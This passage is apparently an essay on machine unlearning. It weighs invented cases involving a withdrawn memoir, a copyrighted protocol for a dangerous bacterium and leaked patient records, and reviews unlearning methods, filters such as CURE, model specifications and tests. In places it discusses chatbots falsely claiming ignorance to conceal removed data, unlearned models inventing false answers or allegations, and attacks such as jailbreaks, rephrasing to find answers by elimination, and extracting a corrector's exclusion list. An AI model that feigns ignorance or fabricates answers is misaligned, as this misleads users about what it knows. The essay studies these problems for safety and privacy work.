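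Hiding that a book was used in training, as *MUSE* requires, can hurt the author. A novelist who wants to sue or negotiate a licence needs to prove that the developer used her book, which is harder if the model shows no trace of it. A developer that removes the text should therefore keep a record of what it trained on and what it removed, and let her see the part about her book.

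## Requests with several purposes in one model

A developer who sorts requests into hazards, personal data and copyright will eventually receive one that fits two of these categories. *MUSE* describes an author who wanted the Harry Potter books forgotten for three reasons, but all three came from the same person. In the invented cases below, several people want different things from the same reply.

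### A withdrawn memoir

Edda Kroon published a memoir, *Salt Stairs*, then withdrew it from sale and asked a developer to stop its chatbot from reproducing the book. One chapter describes her brother Tomas's treatment for alcoholism. Tomas, who is not a public figure, asked the developer to keep his treatment out of the chatbot's replies.

Kroon's copyright covers her text, so the chatbot may still summarise the book, including the chapter on Tomas. But Tomas needs the chatbot not to mention his treatment in any wording or reveal that he complained. A full summary would expose him. The chatbot could protect him by claiming not to know the book, but nobody would believe that, since libraries still lend the book and newspapers reviewed it.

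A short summary that leaves out Tomas's treatment nearly satisfies everyone. Any short summary of a 300-page book omits most of it, so this omission doesn't stand out. If a user asks what the book says about Tomas's drinking, the chatbot can reply that it doesn't discuss private people's health. It has to give the same reply about the relatives in every memoir, because refusing only for Tomas would single him out.

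Tomas's privacy should outweigh the reader's interest in a complete summary, because the reader can still borrow the book, while a disclosure can't be undone. The answer would be different if the chapter described the bribes he took as mayor. Bogen and colleagues note that some deletion laws make exceptions for information already public or in the public interest.

It's also unclear how much the developer should delete. Bogen and colleagues similarly ask whether a request to delete photographs should cover family photos that show other people, or photos where the person is only in the background. Deleting the whole memoir from the training data would also remove what Kroon wrote about a sister who was glad to appear in it. If the developer deleted only the pages on Tomas, the reviews that mention him would remain, and developers don't usually organise training data by the people it describes.

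### A copyrighted protocol for a dangerous organism

A publisher owns the copyright in a laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous bacterium and sends the developer a takedown request. The safety team also wants to keep the procedure out of the chatbot's replies.

If copyright were the only concern, the chatbot could explain the steps in its own words, but for the safety team a paraphrase is as bad as the original. A refusal satisfies both requirements because it copies nothing and withholds the procedure. Readers lose an explanation that copyright law would have allowed, but the law doesn't oblige anybody to give it, so safety can take priority without harming the publisher.

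If the developer files the request under copyright only, a filter such as MemFree, which replaces a blocked word sequence with the model's next choice, could produce a reworded protocol with every step intact. The open notice that suits a novel would also do harm, because it would direct an attacker to the right document: "The publisher has asked us not to reproduce this protocol, but I can tell you where to buy it." The chatbot should say that it can't help with growing the organism, without mentioning the protocol.

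The order changes for approved laboratories. OpenAI, for example, offers its life-sciences model GPT-6 Rosalind Research only to approved customers, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A model could explain the steps to a researcher with that kind of approval, but approval doesn't give her a licence to the text, so the block on copying still applies. The developer should record both reasons for the removal, because one can lapse while the other still holds.

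### Leaked patient records

Suppose the list that named Marta Ilves was part of a larger leak that included the full notes of 40,000 patients. The notes show that the clinic gave pregnant women a drug known to harm unborn children.

The patients don't want the chatbot to reveal their illnesses, and many object to the developer training on their notes at all. The women who took the drug have a strong interest in knowing what the clinic did, and every patient needs to know about the leak.

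No single reply can serve all these purposes. Claiming ignorance of the clinic would falsely reassure a patient who asked whether her records had leaked, and describing the clinic's prescribing from the notes would mean using stolen records. The developer has to separate the questions. The chatbot can decline to discuss any individual's health and answer questions about the leak and the drug from published reports. The developer can remove the notes at the next retraining.

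The patients' privacy should outweigh the notes' value as evidence, since investigators can read the notes under confidentiality rules without a chatbot. But it shouldn't keep the model from discussing news of the leak, which needn't name any patient. Retraining may also take longer than the law allows. According to Bogen and colleagues, California's privacy act gives a business 45 business days to reply to a deletion request, or 90 with an extension, though some laws make allowances when deletion would take disproportionate effort.

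The restrictions in these three cases are fairly easy to combine, because the chatbot can withhold whatever any one purpose requires. The explanations are harder to combine, because being open about what was removed suits a publisher but could expose Tomas or draw attention to the protocol. Where purposes overlap, the chatbot should give the least revealing explanation that is still true.

### Three styles of answer in one chatbot

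Under the purpose rule, one chatbot might refuse questions about hazards, claim ignorance about people and summarise books. A user who noticed this could tell from the style of a reply why the developer had removed something. This does no harm in the cases of the virus and the novel, where the reason is obvious anyway. It could harm Ilves, as in the earlier calculation, unless the chatbot claims ignorance about strangers just as often.

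When requests overlap, the response styles conflict. If the chatbot summarises *Salt Stairs* in detail and then says it doesn't know whether Kroon has a brother, the contradiction reveals more than a refusal would.

Users also have to decide whether to believe "I don't know", since a model can say it whether or not it is true. The method in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes this harder. It aims to make small models forget real topics, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and decline questions about them in natural language. It bases the refusal on the original model's replies to questions about things that don't exist. For one model, the refusal was "I am unable to verify this information."

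This hides the removal well, because the model gives much the same reply about a forgotten event as about an imaginary one. But anyone who had learned to take that reply as a hint that an event never happened would now have reason to doubt the Challenger disaster. Peleg and colleagues also found that starting the refusal with "Unfortunately," made forgetting more thorough. If the original model seldom starts that way, the word reveals which questions are about forgotten material.

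A developer could limit the loss of trust by having the chatbot falsely claim ignorance only about private people, so that someone asking about tax law needn't worry. But users couldn't check that the developer kept to this. A uniform refusal to discuss private people's health avoids the problem because it leaves "I don't know" for real ignorance. The chatbot's response styles would then match subjects that everybody can know about, and none would identify a person.

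### Pasted text, search results and memory

Changing a chatbot's parameters can't stop forgotten content from returning while the chatbot is running. A user can paste the clinic list into the prompt, or the chatbot can find it in a web search. A chatbot with a memory can also bring up a diagnosis that the same user mentioned in an earlier conversation. The rule therefore has to cover the whole system, and the right behaviour depends on how the content returned as well as why it was unlearned.

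Summarizing a novel chapter that a user has pasted harms nobody, because the user already has the text. A user who pastes the bacterial protocol may not understand it, and a chatbot that explains a step or corrects an error gives him something new. The safety refusal should therefore cover pasted text. With the clinic list, translating a patient's own entry helps her, while matching the names to addresses would make the leak worse.

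An earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, applied the same rule to information hazards and sensitive personal data. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises this version, from February 2025, as treating both as restricted content, which the model could transform if the user supplied it. This rule is sensible for a patient's own diagnosis, but on its own it would be too permissive for a hazardous protocol that the user doesn't yet understand.

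A chatbot with web search can fetch information the user didn't have, as a search engine does. In the 2019 delisting ruling, the European court wanted Google to prevent, or at least "seriously discourage", users from reaching the delisted links by searching for the person's name. If a user asks whether Marta Ilves has epilepsy, and the chatbot searches the web for her name and reports what it finds, it does what the delisting was supposed to stop. The developer should apply the rule on private people's health both before and after the search. Copied text needs the same care, which is why CoTaEval tested retrieved articles separately from memorised ones.

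Memory is the newest of the three routes. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the Model Spec of October 2026 has a section on using context, memory and personalisation in proportion and with respect for privacy and the user's control. In Ilves's case the user's control isn't enough, because the user is her colleague and the information is about her illness.

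### Checking replies against a list of exclusions

Developers often filter out dangerous or private questions before they reach the model, but a filter can miss a question that avoids the obvious words. Checking the reply covers every source of information, because a diagnosis has to appear in the reply to be disclosed, whether it came from the parameters, the prompt or a website.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, built a system of this kind, called CURE. The developer keeps a list of facts that the chatbot must not reveal. For each question, the system works as follows:

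1. The unmodified model drafts a reply.
2. A search program compares the words of the question and the draft with the list and picks the closest entries.
3. A corrector, which is a small set of extra parameters attached to the model for this step, reads the question, the draft and those entries, and produces one score for "leak" and one for "no leak".
4. If the first score exceeds the second by enough, the corrector rewrites the draft. Otherwise the user receives the draft unchanged.

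The test in the last step is

σ(z_leak − z_noleak) > τ, with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, and τ is the developer's threshold. If the scores are 3 and 1, the difference is 2 and σ is 0.88, so with a threshold of 0.5 the corrector rewrites the draft.

The main advantage is that a new request needs only a new entry, not further training. Kim and colleagues sent 20 requests one after another. CURE kept its general ability throughout, while a model unlearned with RMU fell to about 75% of its original ability and still leaked nearly 40% as much as the original model. CURE added 14 million parameters, and replies on TOFU took 1.32 times as long. The slowdown should be smaller in ordinary use, which should involve fewer corrections than a benchmark full of forbidden questions.

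Checking the reply helps with indirect questions. One of TOFU's invented authors has a father who is a civil engineer. When asked about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books", both the RMU model and a system that filters questions still gave his profession. Over all such questions, RMU reduced leakage by 6.7%, the question filter by 11.2% and CURE, which checks the reply, by 69.2%. Nearly a third of the leakage remained with CURE.

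CURE also makes up false answers. It described the author's father as a renowned artist in reply to one question and as a chef in reply to the indirect question, so anyone who asked both would notice the contradiction. On hazardous biology questions, CURE chose one of the four options 97.4% of the time but was right only 0.08% of the time. That is so far below chance that a user who kept rephrasing the question could find the right answer by elimination. A developer could avoid both problems by training the corrector to give a uniform refusal instead of a substitute answer.

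Like any filter, CURE also has to store what the developer promised to forget. To protect Ilves, its list would include a readable line such as "Marta Ilves has epilepsy", because the search program matches words. For the safety team, the list would contain the most dangerous facts the developer could find. A thief would learn more from the list than from months of questioning the chatbot. When somebody asks about a listed fact, the system also shows the relevant entries to the corrector, so an attack that made the corrector repeat its instructions could leak them.

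The developer could reduce this risk by listing subjects instead of facts, such as "methods of making a virus more transmissible" or "private people's health". Kim and colleagues tested lists of specific information, so the corrector may not work as well with general descriptions.

### What developers' published rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish principles for how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares it with the latest revision of OpenAI's guidelines. OpenAI's rules on privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge have changed over several versions.

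The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had separate rules on respecting creators' rights and protecting people's privacy, but it put information hazards and sensitive personal data in one category of restricted content. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said the model should never provide detailed bomb instructions or violate personal privacy, and encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on an earlier version, proposed splitting its rule on information hazards into one about catastrophic harms and one about self-harm, because one has to be much harder to get around. The same reasoning supports separate rules for a bacterial protocol and a person's diagnosis, which call for different exceptions and different strictness.

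OpenAI also ranks its rules by authority. Its *Model Release Notes* state that since September 2025 the highest level, Root, has contained the parts of the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation. Such a ranking could settle some conflicts between purposes. Refusals about weapons belong at the top, while a publisher building a chatbot for its own books could be allowed to override a block on copying.

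The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* commits the company to protecting people's privacy and, in products such as ChatGPT, to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It also commits OpenAI to being more transparent when it significantly changes a model's behaviour, for instance because of local laws. Secret removals are hard to reconcile with that commitment, but OpenAI could announce a general rule about private people's health without exposing anyone.

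The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, groups its guidance under five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents them as a way for models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. One value is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that still holds Ilves's diagnosis but says it has never heard of her is not being truthful about what it knows. The change to "safe completion" in 2025 also favours openness, since OpenAI expected it to make replies near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent.

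These rules fit a modified version of the purpose rule, in which the purpose determines what the chatbot withholds and one standard of honesty governs how it describes the gap. But OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. Tomas Kroon's treatment would be a more instructive example.

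### Tests for each purpose

After choosing the replies, a developer still has to check that the chatbot gives them when it should and not otherwise. Peleg and colleagues argue that forgetting and keeping knowledge are unequal tasks. The facts to forget are few, but the model must withhold them however somebody asks. The knowledge to keep is everything else, and nobody can list all of it.

Their benchmark, SUITE, covers four real topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic they wrote 25 facts and asked about each one in three ways. A direct question names the topic ("How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"). A reverse question supplies the fact and asks for the topic. An indirect question refers to the topic without naming it ("the disaster of January 1986"). Each question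 has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no variant elicits it.

When Peleg and colleagues used RMU to make a model forget the Challenger disaster, it revealed only 4% of the facts in reply to direct questions. On the stricter test, the figure was 80% with indirect questions added and 100% with reverse questions. RMU is the usual method for removing hazardous knowledge, so this is a bad sign for the safety team, although the test used historical facts and a small model.

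To measure over-forgetting, they wrote questions at 16 distances from the forgotten topic. The nearest questions are about the shuttle before the disaster, such as the year of its first flight, and the farthest are about subjects such as other accidents and space missions. They first trained models on ordinary data, which had only direct questions to forget and no questions from the nearest group to keep. The original model answered 44% of the nearest questions correctly. After unlearning with six methods, including their own, the scores were between 0% and 16%. General knowledge barely changed with five of the six methods, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed the damage.

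Unlearning can also damage a model's responses to a particular word, whatever the subject. When asked which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear twice, the RMU model repeated "Answer". The word caused problems whenever it had a capital letter, but not otherwise. Ilves is also the name of a Finnish ice hockey club, so a developer who removes her data should check that the chatbot can still discuss hockey.

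Training on SUITE's own data, which includes near neighbours and look-alike questions, improved every method except RMU. These are the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters after it had unlearned the four topics one after another, in percentages averaged over the topics:

| Method | Forgotten facts still obtainable | Gibberish replies on forgotten topics | Nearest questions answered correctly | All kept questions answered correctly |
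|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 0.4 | 44.0 | 53.2 |
| Loss ascent with retain term | 38 | 84.1 | 17.3 | 47.4 |
| Negative preference optimization | 29 | 25.3 | 24.0 | 43.3 |
| "No idea" training | 14 | 77.2 | 25.3 | 50.0 |
| Peleg and colleagues' method | 3 | 0.0 | 38.7 | 51.6 |

This method is clearly the best of these, and asking in French or Spanish or through role-playing didn't bring out more of the removed knowledge. It still lost about five points, and about nine on a different model, on the questions closest to that knowledge, which for a virus are the ones a vaccine researcher asks.

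The Spears topic is close to a privacy request, since the model has to forget a painful episode in the singer's life but keep the rest of what it knows about her. When asked about a well-known incident in 2007, the original model correctly said that she had shaved her head. After unlearning with either of two older methods, the model made up sexual allegations instead. A test that checked only whether the true fact was gone would have given both replies full marks.

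The tests below follow from these results and from earlier sections. For a request with several purposes, the developer should run every relevant test on the same finished system, with search and memory switched on. The developer should also add questions that combine the purposes, such as what *Salt Stairs* says about Tomas.

| Purpose | Test | Good result | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
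| Hazardous knowledge | Ask directly, in reverse and indirectly, attempt jailbreaks, and paste in part of a procedure. If the parameters are public, train the model further on related text. | No variant yields the procedure, and harmless questions on neighbouring biology get answers as good as before. | A low multiple-choice score, or one far below chance |
| Personal data | Ask the same questions, with follow-ups, about erased people, similar strangers and namesakes. | Replies of the same kinds at the same rates for erased people and strangers, with no invented illnesses | A high refusal rate for erased people alone |
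| Copyright | Give the opening of a passage and look for long copies and close rewordings. Then ask for facts and a summary. | No long copy or close imitation, and facts as accurate as before | Low word overlap from a model that can no longer discuss the book |
| Unlawful training | Compare the model with one trained without the data, on new tasks as well as the original material. | The same scores, including on skills the data taught | Refusals on the original material |
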